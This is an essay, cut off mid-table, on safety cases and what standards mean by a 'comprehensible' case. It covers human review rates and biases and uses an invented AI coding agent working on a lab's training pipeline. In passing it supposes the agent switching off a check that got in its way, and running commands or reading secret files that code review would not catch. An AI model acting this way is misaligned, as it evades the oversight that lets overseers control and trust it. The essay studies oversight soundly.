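# The comprehensibility requirement for safety arguments and its limits at AI scale

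## What a safety case is and who reviews it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and other people review it before they allow the system into service. In Britain, nuclear operators, offshore oil companies, railways and the armed forces all make safety cases. Some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have recently included safety cases in their safety policies, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023) requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A case becomes hard to make comprehensible when it, or its supporting evidence, is too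 long for people to read.

A safety case includes the whole argument and everything it relies on, including test results, analyses and design records, so it is rarely a single document and is often spread across several databases. People usually read the safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at one moment in the system's life. The Ministry's guidance for its equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), allows for anything from a few pages, for low-risk equipment, to the extensive requirements of a nuclear licence. *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (Froome, 2005) describes Bowman, a British military radio and data system that involved over a hundred individual safety cases with complex dependencies among them. Under the ASEMS procedure, reviewers and signatories approve the report rather than the body of evidence itself,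 so the person who signed for a large system was signing a summary well before AI was involved.

### Where safety cases came from

British safety cases grew out of accidents. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, and a further Act in 1965 required nuclear operators to produce safety cases. Most other industries still worked under piecemeal rules, in which officials mandated a fix after each accident and could not keep up with new technology. Lord Robens led a review of that system from 1970, and the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set general goals instead. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive, wrote that the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant profoundly influenced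 the approach to hazardous sites on land. In 1988 the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry led to the offshore safety case regulations of 1992.

A checklist is easier to inspect than an argument, but it records lessons from earlier accidents and suits a technology that changes slowly. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, argues that compliance with accepted practice works where long experience supports it, while a fast-moving field needs a method that lets engineers reach the same goal by different routes. Goal-based regulation therefore states the required result and leaves the operator, who knows the system best, to show how it will be achieved. This makes review harder, because the inspector has to judge whether the reasoning holds rather than look for each item on a list. Froome remarks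 that goal-based standards need considerably more interpretation than prescriptive ones. If reviewers stop judging the reasoning, the case becomes what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is an assertion about the system. Evidence is the tests, analyses or records that support it. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and it is the part authors most often leave out. Tim Kelly, an engineer whose 1998 thesis at the University of York shaped the field, observed that they tend to pile up evidence without explaining how it relates to the safety requirements. He also considered an argument unfounded if it has no evidence.

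The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a guide from the regulator of British military flying, contains worked examples that fit together into a small tree:

- **Top claim:** the aircraft is acceptably safe for a stated operation in a stated environment.
  - The aircraft is safe to operate.
  - The crew and their commanders are operating it safely.
    - Suitable orders and procedures are in place.
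    - Supervisors authorise and oversee every flight.
    - The aircrew are competent.
      - They are qualified. *Evidence:* course reports, instructors' certificates.
      - They have flown recently enough. *Evidence:* logbooks, the squadron's tracking records.
      - Examiners test them periodically. *Evidence:* the orders that require the tests, and records that the tests take place.

Each claim rests on the ones beneath it until the branch ends in evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. For example, someone has to explain why training, recent practice and periodic testing are together enough for competence, and a reviewer has to decide whether to believe that explanation. The top claim also means little until the author specifies its context: the version of the aircraft, its equipment, the kind of operation, and how much risk is acceptable.

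One item of evidence can support several claims. In the manual, the logbooks help to show both that instructors are qualified and that crews fly often enough. Logbooks are reliable evidence only if people keep them properly, so the manual lists a separate item, proof that supervisors check them every month. Much of the evidence in a real safety case is a record like this, showing that people keep doing something.

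The arguments in a safety case differ in strength. Bishop and colleagues distinguish deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof or an exhaustive test, from probabilistic arguments, which use statistics to quantify reliability, and qualitative arguments, which appeal to things only indirectly related to safety, such as staff experience or compliance with a quality standard. Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments to probabilistic ones, and either to qualitative ones. Part of an argument may also be sound in form but lack evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which British safety engineers wrote by consensus, calls such an argument valid but unsupported. Missing evidence is normal early in a project but a problem once someone has to approve the case.

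Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses a rectangle for a claim (a "goal"), a parallelogram for a reasoning step (a "strategy"), and a circle for a reference to an item of evidence (a "solution"). Other shapes hold context and assumptions. Arrows link the shapes and may not form loops, so no claim can support itself. A diagram makes it easier to see which claims depend on which evidence and assumptions, but, as the standard warns, it does not make the argument any truer. The Military Aviation Authority drew its own example in PowerPoint to show that the thinking matters more than the software.

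### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or an item of evidence. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up, phrased as an "unless" clause.

Defeaters come in three types, according to what they attack, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names. The examples here use the aircrew branch, with some made-up details. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a pilot who failed last month's test and is still flying. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as crews filling in their logbooks from memory. An undercutting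 defeater accepts the evidence and the lower claims but attacks the inference drawn from them. For example, every pilot is qualified, in practice and recently tested, but all of this was done in daylight and the operation takes place at night.

Some of these problems take more understanding to find than others. A clerk can compare logbook dates with a minimum requirement without knowing what the logbook is for. A reviewer has to consider the claim and the evidence together to notice that all the flying happened by day.

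*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out a procedure for settling a defeater once someone has raised it. The team gathers evidence and either refutes the defeater and drops it, or sustains it and changes the argument or the system. The team may also accept some doubts as residual and keep them on the record. Until the team has dealt with every defeater in one of these ways, the case is incomplete and its top claim lacks support. The procedure cannot address defeaters that nobody has thought of.

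The people who write a safety case are badly placed to think of defeaters, or reasons to doubt it, because their job is to argue in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming the practice, identifies confirmation bias as a natural hazard of the work and recommends a systematic, documented search for defeaters. It suggests writing a countercase, which is a full case for the opposite of the top claim. The ASEMS guidance similarly asks people to keep trying to refute the evidence and arguments for as long as the system exists. Gohar and colleagues, however, reviewed 46 papers and found that teams record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out why they raised or dismissed one, which makes it hard for a later reviewer to check their judgement.

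### Who writes, checks and signs

The **author** builds the argument and gathers the evidence. In British defence this is often a contractor, but a named member of the Ministry's project team owns the case throughout. A contractor should not write the case alone. The Military Aviation Authority wants operators and maintainers involved, and considers an argument from one expert in the drawing software weaker than one from a team that knows how people will use the aircraft.

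The **assessor** judges whether the safety case is sound and is independent of the people who wrote it. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) do this for British nuclear sites, using the ONR's published principles.

The **independent safety auditor** is a post found mostly in defence. The title is misleading because an audit ordinarily checks whether people followed their plan, while in practice this auditor also assesses the quality of the work. Froome, who helped to write the 1991 standard that created the post, recalls that the draft said "independent safety assessor" until a steering committee changed the last word at a late stage, and that people have been confused about the scope of the role ever since. Under the current Ministry of Defence standard, a contractor's own safety auditor checks that the contractor has followed its safety plan. The independent auditor, whom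 the Ministry appoints, can also ask whether the plan was good and whether the results are correct.

The auditor may not write any part of the safety case. Froome calls it a classic problem that contractors, told a passage is unsatisfactory, ask the auditor to rewrite it. An auditor who agreed would then be responsible for part of the argument under review. The project team takes full responsibility for safety and may overrule the auditor's recommendations, though the present ASEMS rules require anyone who rejects independent advice to justify the decision with argument and evidence.

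The **decision-maker** accepts the risk and approves, limits or refuses use of the system. Only people the Ministry of Defence standard calls "accountable persons" can judge whether a risk is tolerable, and the "duty holder" who commands an operation is legally and personally answerable for it. The ASEMS procedure distinguishes three kinds of signature. A signatory who agrees a report confirms that it fairly represents the situation as far as they know, one who endorses it confirms that it meets policy and good practice, and one who authorises it accepts responsibility. Even if a case concludes that the system is not safe enough, the duty holder must still decide whether to use it.

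These people read the safety case at different levels of detail. According to ASEMS, the approver is likely to want a concise summary, while a regulator is likely to want far more technical detail. The decision-maker therefore relies on other people to understand most of the case, which makes sense as long as those people do understand it.

### An invented example

The following fictional example recurs in later sections. A laboratory wants to let an AI coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, work on the laboratory's training pipeline. The pipeline is the software that produces new models, so a fault or a deliberate change there could pass into every later model. The laboratory's safety team writes a safety case whose top claim is that the agent is safe to use for this work, inside the laboratory's systems, under stated controls.

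| Part of the case | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Supporting claims beneath the top claim | 400 |
| Lines of AI-written code on which those claims depend | 300,000 |
| Evaluation transcripts, each a record of one test of the agent | 1,000,000 |

The structure is the same as in the aircrew tree and can be attacked in the same ways. A transcript might show the agent switching off a check that got in its way, which would rebut a claim about its behaviour. The program that scores the transcripts might score some of them wrongly, which would undermine the evidence. Or the test tasks might differ so much from the real pipeline that good conduct in a million tests shows little about conduct in the pipeline. An independent assessor has to look for all these problems, and a named executive then has to decide.

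Suppose the code passes its tests, reviewers find nothing wrong in the transcripts they open, and other AI systems go through the 400 claims without reporting a defeater. Suppose also that nobody at the laboratory, including the assessor, can fully explain why the agent is safe. The executive might refuse on that ground, because no one can properly challenge a case they cannot follow, and there may be a defeater that no check was looking for. A colleague might reply that people sensibly trust many things they cannot explain, and that what matters is justified confidence, a degree of belief that the evidence warrants whether or not the believer can say why the claim is true. They disagree about whether someone must understand the case or whether justified confidence in it is enough.

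## What standards mean by a comprehensible case

Defence Standard 00-056 makes comprehensibility a condition of contract for British defence suppliers, which gives some support to the executive who refuses to approve a case that nobody can explain. How much support it gives depends on what "comprehensibility" means, and the standard leaves that open.

### The definition from 1991 to 2023

The Ministry of Defence issued an interim version of the standard on 5 April 1991 and replaced it with Issue 2 in December 1996. Another interim version, Issue 3, followed in December 2004. The present definition dates back at least to Issue 4, which the Ministry published in June 2007. Issue 6 appeared around June 2015, the date of DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin for the Ministry's procurement staff. The Military Aviation Authority dates Issue 7 to 28 February 2017.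 The latest issue of Part 1, which contains the requirements, appears to be Issue 8 of 14 October 2023.

Issue 8 keeps the three adjectives from Issue 4, "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but changes the text around them. The definition now covers products and services as well as systems, and it adds that a case runs through the whole life of what it covers and includes the people and procedures involved. The Ministry of Defence also changed every "should" in Part 1 to "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. Under Clause 3.2.1, "shall" marks a requirement with objectively verifiable criteria, from which a contractor may depart only by agreement. The standard uses "shall" for comprehensibility, but its list of definitions has no entry for "comprehensible".

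### What Issue 8 requires of the contractor

Clause 10.2.2 makes the definition an obligation on the contractor. It does not specify a reader, and it applies the adjectives to the whole safety case rather than to the report.

Clause 10.2.11 adds that the contractor must demonstrate that the arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy". Making a case more comprehensive makes it harder to comprehend, because the reader has to follow every hazard, test and operating condition the contractor adds. Clause 10.2.10 gives the reader still more to follow by requiring diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the argument.

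The Ministry comes closest to addressing this conflict in Note 6 to clause 10.2. It says that a single safety case may reduce complexity and so be easier to comprehend, but may also become oversized. It advises considering the choice and preferring a single case where possible, but does not give a size at which a case becomes too large.

Clauses 9.8.4 and 9.9.3 require the contractor to record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind its risk estimation and risk evaluation, so that other people can review and reconstruct them. In risk estimation the contractor works out how severe and how likely each possible accident would be. In risk evaluation it compares the results with agreed criteria. Suppose an engineer estimates that the brake on a ship's winch will fail once in 50,000 lifts. A reviewer who sees only that figure can do little except accept or reject it. With the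 test results and the engineer's reason for halving the maker's own figure, the reviewer can work through to the same number or find the step they disagree with.

Under Issue 4, the contractor had to keep the record behind its risk estimates in the safety case itself. Under Issue 8, that record belongs in the information set, the much larger store of design and analysis data from which the contractor draws the case's evidence. This should shorten the case, but a reader who wants to know where a number came from now has to look outside it. The information set must be complete enough for people to review and repeat all the safety-relevant design and analysis work.

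Clause 10.3.2 requires a safety case report to include enough of the argument and evidence that a reader could "in principle" get from it to the complete case, or to any evidence against the safety claims. The words "in principle" matter because, according to another note, the contractor might not deliver the full case. The Ministry may then hold only the report. An independent safety auditor, if the Ministry appoints one, would need access to the data behind the case.

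The standard makes a concession on traceability for machine learning. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement back to the hazard it came from and forward to the part of the design that meets it. A note to clause 9.4 calls this fundamental, because without it people cannot understand how low-level work contributes to meeting the requirements. In ordinary software an engineer can point to the lines of code that stop the winch when the load is too heavy, but training a neural network spreads that behaviour over many numerical weights. Where machine learning prevents this tracing, the contractor may offer other arguments that the system meets its requirements, provided that it keeps to the intent of each requirement and documents the approach in its safety management plan.

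The stated purpose of these substitute arguments is to protect the validity of the hazard log, the running record of hazards and their status. The notes do not explain how a reader can regain the understanding that the trace used to provide. A contractor might satisfy the notes with a large statistical test, which could justify confidence that the winch stops without explaining why it does.

### How the adjectives come apart

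The standard lists the three qualities together, but a case can have one and lack another. A case is valid if, for this use of the system in this environment, its conclusion follows from the evidence. It is compelling if it persuades its reader, and comprehensible if its reader can follow it. Three imaginary suppliers of the winch illustrate the difference.

A safety case can be compelling but invalid. One supplier reports that 3,000 of its winches have worked on fishing boats for twenty years without a broken cable, which most people would find persuasive. But the navy wants the winch for lifting survivors out of the sea in storms, and the fishing boats stayed in harbour in that weather.

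Another supplier uses a program to check every combination of load, wave height and cable wear, and the program correctly derives that the cable holds in all of them. The derivation is 40,000 pages of symbols long. This case is valid but incomprehensible, so a reader would be unlikely to notice if it contained an error.

The last supplier writes a single page, which argues that the drum can crush a hand, so a sign warns sailors to keep clear. Anyone can follow this argument and see that it is weak, because one tired sailor could miss the sign. Clause 9.5.3 ranks such administrative measures fourth of six, below removing the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, and engineering controls such as a guard.

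The single page is probably the least dangerous of the three, since its reader can reject it. Inge, Gardner and Brooking make a related point in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, adapting a remark by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. They write that it is difficult to make a case so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, and far easier to make one so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies. Comprehensibility is valuable because it lets readers find out whether they are right to be persuaded, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The fishing-boat argument is easy to follow, and a reader who knew nothing about rescues at sea would still miss its flaw.

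### Four readings of the word

On the narrowest reading, a case is comprehensible if it is **legible sentence by sentence**. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors published in June 2026, recommends succinct language and treats technical language that users cannot follow as a symptom of a poor case. Each page only has to be clear to the person checking it, so a metallurgist can read the metallurgy and a programmer the software. This reading is the easiest to satisfy and gives the least protection. In the example of the AI coding agent, 400 people could each check one of the 400 supporting claims and find it clear. None of them would notice if claim 12 assumed that the agent had no network access and claim 340 relied on the agent to download security updates.

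A more demanding reading is that someone can **grasp the case as a whole**, knowing its main claims, what each rests on, and which assumptions would invalidate the case if they were false. ASEMS guidance suggests this reading when it describes a safety case as a single, coherent argument, even though writers will usually break it into more detailed ones. The nuclear guide likewise recommends that the overall safety report be meaningful when read on its own. Assessors and decision-makers most need this kind of comprehension because they have to judge the whole case.

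Inge and colleagues give an engineering reason for taking this reading seriously. Safety emerges from the interactions among the parts of a complex system, so showing that a warship's components are safe is not enough to show that the warship is. They also consider it impractical for a warship's operator to sign off a separate case for every component. The operator therefore has to understand the case through an abridgement that someone else made. Size is a bigger problem for this reading than for any other, because a reader's memory does not grow with the length of the case.

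The clauses on records support a different idea, that people can **reconstruct the case on demand**. Nobody has to hold the whole argument in mind, as long as a competent person who doubts a particular step can work it out again from the records. This works much better for large cases, since readers spend time only on the steps they choose to check. But a case can meet this test even if nobody has ever reconstructed it. Repeating an analysis can also fall well short of understanding it. A reviewer at the laboratory could rerun the scoring program on all million transcripts, get identical scores, and reproduce whatever mistake the program made the first time.

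Finally, a comprehensible case may be one that is **usable by the operator**. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), the current policy on the safety of military equipment, specifies that a safety case is to be "understood by the operators", with training where appropriate, and available in formats that suit the workforce. It is somewhat unclear how binding this is, because the policy defines "must" as compulsory and "should" as good practice but uses "is to be" here.

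Operators need less information than the assessor. The sailor at the winch has to know the maximum load, the worst sea in which the winch may be used, and what to do if the brake slips, and can know all this without seeing a stress calculation. Issue 8 therefore provides different summaries for different readers. The safety case report is for the accountable people who acquire the equipment, the "information set safety summary" is for operators and for engineers fitting it into a larger system, and the "command summary" is for those accountable for it in service. The weakness is that operators can fully understand their instructions even when the safety case behind them is wrong.

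A contractor can improve a case on one of these readings and damage it on another. Cutting a report to ten pages helps a ship's captain but may leave the assessor unable to find the evidence. Clause 10.2.2 is most naturally read as being about grasping the case as a whole, since "compelling" and "valid" also describe a whole argument. But a contractor can most easily show that it has met the clauses about records. The laboratory's safety team could keep every transcript, calculation and line of code in good order, so that its case could be reconstructed, even if nobody grasped it.

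### Definitions that leave the word out

British defence bodies use the three adjectives widely. ASEMS quotes them from the standard, and the Military Aviation Authority applies them to aircraft together with the ground systems on which safe flight depends. Other definitions omit "comprehensible". Adelard, a London safety consultancy, uses "convincing and valid". The definition ONR uses requires argument and evidence that justify nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. Even JSP 815, in its list of what teams should be able to demonstrate about their equipment, mentions only a documented and structured argument with supporting evidence.

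The omission matters less than it might seem to. An argument can hardly convince a careful reader who has not followed it, though its bulk may convince a careless one. ONR instead requires the organisation that owns the case to understand it, including the standards applied in it, its assumptions, and the limits and conditions that follow from it. The owner must also have the technical ability to understand safety work it buys from other firms. These duties are more exacting than the defence standard's word "comprehensible", because they specify who must understand what.

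The nuclear guide, which merges two older ones to cut repetition, also lists nine qualities of an adequate safety case. For each, it gives typical symptoms of failure drawn from experience with poor cases.

| Quality | What it requires | A symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The case matches the plant, people and processes as they are | The authors lack knowledge of the facility |
| Usable | All users can get hold of the case and understand it | Readers cannot easily follow the claims and arguments |
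| Complete | It covers all activities, faults, hazards and legal requirements | The fault analysis gives too little attention to combined hazards |
| Evidential | Verifiable evidence supports the claims | Expert judgement goes without enough challenge |
| Robust | It applies sound safety principles in proportion to the risk | Probabilistic arguments compensate for poor engineering evidence |
| Integrated | It accounts for other facilities and for services such as power | No "route map" shows how the parts fit together |
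| Balanced | It recognises weaknesses and uncertainty | A "good news culture" plays down the difficulties |
| Forward-thinking | It covers the facility's whole life, including waste and decommissioning | The case for an ageing plant relies on the original design |
| Implementable | It identifies what people must do to make the claims true | Requirements lie scattered through the text |

The "usable" quality deals directly with comprehension. The guide names the users: operators and maintainers, the supervisors and managers who rely on the case for decisions, and the technical staff who write and maintain it. It does not list regulators. The case should allow for independent review but be written for the organisation that runs the site. Some symptoms under other headings are also failures of comprehension. Without a route map, a reader may understand every part but not the whole, and an operator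 will struggle to use requirements scattered through the text.

Under "balanced", ONR adds a provision that none of the defence standard's three adjectives covers. Anyone writing about a novel system should show, from research and development, that they have the necessary understanding of how it behaves. This provision concerns understanding of the system itself, while the others concern understanding of the document. If the laboratory wrote a short, clear case admitting that nobody knows why the agent behaves well, a reader would easily understand the case but still not understand the agent.

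### The missing test

None of these documents contains a test or measure of comprehensibility. This is most awkward for the Ministry of Defence, because its own standard describes a requirement as something with objectively verifiable criteria. A company bidding for a contract must supply a matrix showing which clauses it will comply with in full, but for clause 10.2.2 the standard gives no criterion for "comprehensible", such as a length limit or an exercise in which a reader explains the argument back to whoever wrote it.

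ONR comes closest to proposing a test. When users cannot understand the language of a case, its guide suggests this may be because the authors did not involve them or because nobody carried out a "usability" test. The guide does not describe such a test, so the site's owner would have to decide who takes it and what counts as passing.

For ships, aircraft and other large or complex systems, ASEMS requires teams to assess the delivered report with a Safety Case Maturity Tool, which the Ministry keeps on an internal site. The tool compares the report with a generic model of an ideal safety case so the team can identify gaps and decide how to control them. This comparison can reveal a missing section, but somebody would have to question a reader to learn whether anyone understood the sections that are present.

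A winch and a warship need very different safety cases, and Inge and colleagues accept that the requirement's flexibility over format, structure and rigour lets each project find a suitable approach. They also report that this flexibility makes the requirement ambiguous and leads to inefficiency. Audits by the Military Aviation Authority similarly found that in military flying a robust safety case was poorly defined and therefore poorly understood.

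In practice, the safety committee, the auditor and the accountable person who signs the case decide whether it is comprehensible. It counts as comprehensible if none of them objects that they could not follow it. The requirement therefore has some effect, provided that reviewers notice when they no longer understand the argument and are willing to admit it.

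## How much a human reviewer can read and how many errors reading finds

The comprehensibility requirement relies on reviewers to notice when they can no longer follow a safety case, but a reviewer can follow every page and still miss a fault. Reading can be treated as a test with a speed and an error rate. The error rate depends on reviewer sensitivity, the probability that a reviewer who examines a faulty item notices the fault. Software engineers have measured the speed and error rate of reading code since the 1970s, but measurements for safety arguments are scarce.

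### Reading code

The best-known figures come from Fagan's 1976 IBM paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. It describes a formal inspection by a team of four: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the people who designed, coded and tested the program. Each member first studies the material alone. In the meeting, one member talks through every branch of the logic, and the moderator records each error without letting the team stop to solve it. For operating-system code, Fagan advised planning for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. Teams found fewer errors after about two hours, so he allowed at most two two-hour sessions a day.

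Fagan described the purpose of the preparation stage as education. Participants found far fewer errors while studying alone than in the meeting that followed. His procedure assumes that a team has to understand a program before it can find the errors in it.

Fagan measured success as the share of a product's errors that inspection found. In one operating-system project, inspections of the design and code together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. At Aetna, an American insurer, they found 82 percent of the errors in a business program of 4,439 statements. Tests of the individual modules found the rest, and no more turned up in acceptance testing or six months of use. These percentages are probably a little high, because an error that nobody ever found is missing from the total. Fagan also warned that the IBM results might not be typical.

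The Aetna team covered 539 statements an hour in its code meetings, much faster than the IBM guideline, so reading speed depends heavily on the kind of program. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used several hundred inspections and the results of later testing to model how effectiveness varies with the effort spent per thousand lines. The model was then used to set guidelines for preparation and reading speed.

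Planting errors in code lets researchers measure what share of them reviewers find. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in twelve programs of 75 to 528 lines and recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. Developers working unaided found a median of 50 percent of the issues and took 42 minutes on average. Those who started from a review by GPT-4 also found a median of 50 percent, and tended to concentrate on the lines flagged in that review. Only 12 of the 48 reviews in these two groups found every planted issue.

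The programs averaged about 250 lines, so the unassisted developers reviewed very roughly 350 lines an hour. Tufano and colleagues chose programs that any experienced developer could easily understand, and most of the planted issues made the code harder to maintain rather than incorrect. They caution that 24 reviews per group may be too few for firm conclusions. Still, professionals with a short program and plenty of time missed about half of the issues.

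### Reading code that an AI wrote

There appears to be no good measurement of how many faults people find in AI-written code. Researchers have instead studied how people review it.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants spent more time looking at the labelled passages, up to 60 percent more where the code was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to count how many the participants found, so the study does not show whether looking longer helped.

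In real projects, human reviewers exchange 11.8 percent more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that many AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) receive no review. When people do take part, they often steer the agent instead of reviewing the code independently.

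*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human approval of such code becomes a rubber stamp because the code looks correct, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The eye-tracking results don't show this, but those participants had an hour set aside and only four short files to review. A developer with forty changes waiting for review may well behave differently.

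Code review also misses what an agent did while writing the code. An agent may run a command or read a secret file without leaving any trace in the finished code. The fictional laboratory's assessor could read all 300,000 lines and learn nothing about such an action, which would appear only in a transcript. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

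### Reading safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, came closest to measuring how well people review real safety cases. Two of them independently read three published cases and noted each piece of reasoning they thought faulty, then compared notes and agreed on which were fallacies. The cases were for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and a single air traffic system for all European airspace.

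| Case and amount read | Noted by reviewer A | Noted by reviewer B | Noted by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation, 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store, 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace, 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

One branch of the vertical separation case contained four reasons for the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of them were only statements that somebody had specified various parts of the training. A reader checking that each claim had reasons listed under it would have passed this branch.

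The two reviewers found few of the same errors. Some of the difference in the longest diagram arose because reviewer A stopped marking one fallacy after its first few appearances, while reviewer B marked it every time. But each also found two ambiguous passages there that the other did not. In the two-page airspace argument, A missed half of the errors B found, and B missed six of the ten A found. Both noticed that the argument treated each region separately and ignored what happens when one controller hands an aircraft to another.

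Greenwell and colleagues set out to list as many fallacies as possible, not to test whether reviewers agreed. Both reviewers expected to find fallacies and chose cases they could follow without expert knowledge of the industries. The faults had not been planted, so nobody knows how many both reviewers missed. Two of the three cases were preliminary. A fallacy in the argument doesn't make the system unsafe.

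There appears to be no good experiment in which several assessors independently judge the same safety case, one whose flaws the experimenter knows. Nobody seems to have measured how fast people read safety arguments either, although *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues) describes reviewing them as labour-intensive work that needs expensive expertise.

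There is also little evidence on diagrams. In *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, participants answered questions about security risks in healthcare and online banking using either tables or diagrams, and did better with tables on simple questions. This result may not carry over to safety cases, because looking up a stated risk is much easier than noticing that an argument has left one out. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument, which is mainly a question about how people write one. No experiment seems to have given assessors the same flawed argument in prose and in Goal Structuring Notation and counted the faults they found, so the belief that diagrams help assessors find faults rests mostly on engineers' experience.

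### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give that evidence too much weight. In the classic experiment, published in 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. A typical student guessed that the numbers had to rise by two, tried 8, 10, 12, heard that this obeyed the rule, tried a few more sets of the same kind and confidently announced the guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and most students' first announcement was wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it obeys the rule even though the numbers don't rise by two.

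The laboratory could make the same mistake with a million transcripts. If its safety team believes the agent behaves well and writes test tasks on which a well-behaved agent would do well, each success will fit that belief but, like the sequence 8, 10, 12, won't rule out other explanations.

Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in system safety, argues that safety cases invite this bias because people write them to show that a system is safe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quotes her proposal that certification should instead be an attempt to show that the system is unsafe. It also quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft and complained that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants.

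The working group largely accepts the criticism. It observes that most official definitions require an argument that the system is safe, whereas ONR's requires a description of the risks and the measures against them. But it objects to Leveson's remedy, because looking only for danger could bias the case in the other direction. The group would redefine the safety case as an argument about both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system, citing the courts, where prosecution and defence each present a case before anyone decides. It also considers a well-evidenced case successful if the evidence shows that the system has not yet met its top claim, since the people in charge badly need to know that.

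The comparison with a court is weaker than it looks, because a defence lawyer wants the prosecution to fail, while a supplier who writes both sides of a safety case still wants to sell the system. The hostile side would probably need a different author, or at least one rewarded for making it strong. Hobbs reports that earlier researchers found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias, so asking authors to be even-handed may not achieve much. Nobody seems to have tested whether assessors find more faults in a two-sided case.

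### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step explanation of how each one works, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Most people had probably mistaken familiarity with a device for knowledge of its mechanism, and hadn't noticed until they had to explain it.

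Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, applies the idea to safety cases. He argues that reviewers may mistake familiarity, coherence or a tool's fluent output for understanding of the system, and find out only when someone asks them to explain an assumption or say what would change their minds. He extrapolates this from the psychology and reports no experiment on assessors. But it is a serious worry for the comprehensibility requirement, because a reviewer under the illusion has no reason to object that the case is hard to follow.

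The code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues also offers a little evidence that a reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to how much the reviewer has missed. Some developers received a review that already listed every planted issue, while others worked alone and typically missed half the issues. All of them rated their confidence in the review they submitted from 1 to 5. Those with the full list averaged 3.8 and those who worked alone averaged 3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

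### Reading the laboratory's case in full

At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, the 300,000 lines in the example take 2,000 hours of meetings. Four people attend each meeting, and at four hours a day the meetings fill 500 working days. Each person also has to prepare. The table includes everyone's time and assumes a working year of about 1,730 hours.

| Material and method | Reading speed | Person-hours | Working years |
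|---|---|---|---|
| Code, team of four, Fagan's rates for operating systems | 125 lines an hour in preparation, 150 in the meeting | 17,600 | 10 |
| Code, team of four, Aetna's rates for a business program | 709 statements an hour in preparation, 539 in the meeting | 3,900 | 2.3 |
| Code, one developer at the pace in Tufano and colleagues' experiment | about 350 lines an hour | 860 | 0.5 |
| Transcripts, one reader | 5 minutes each | 83,000 | 48 |

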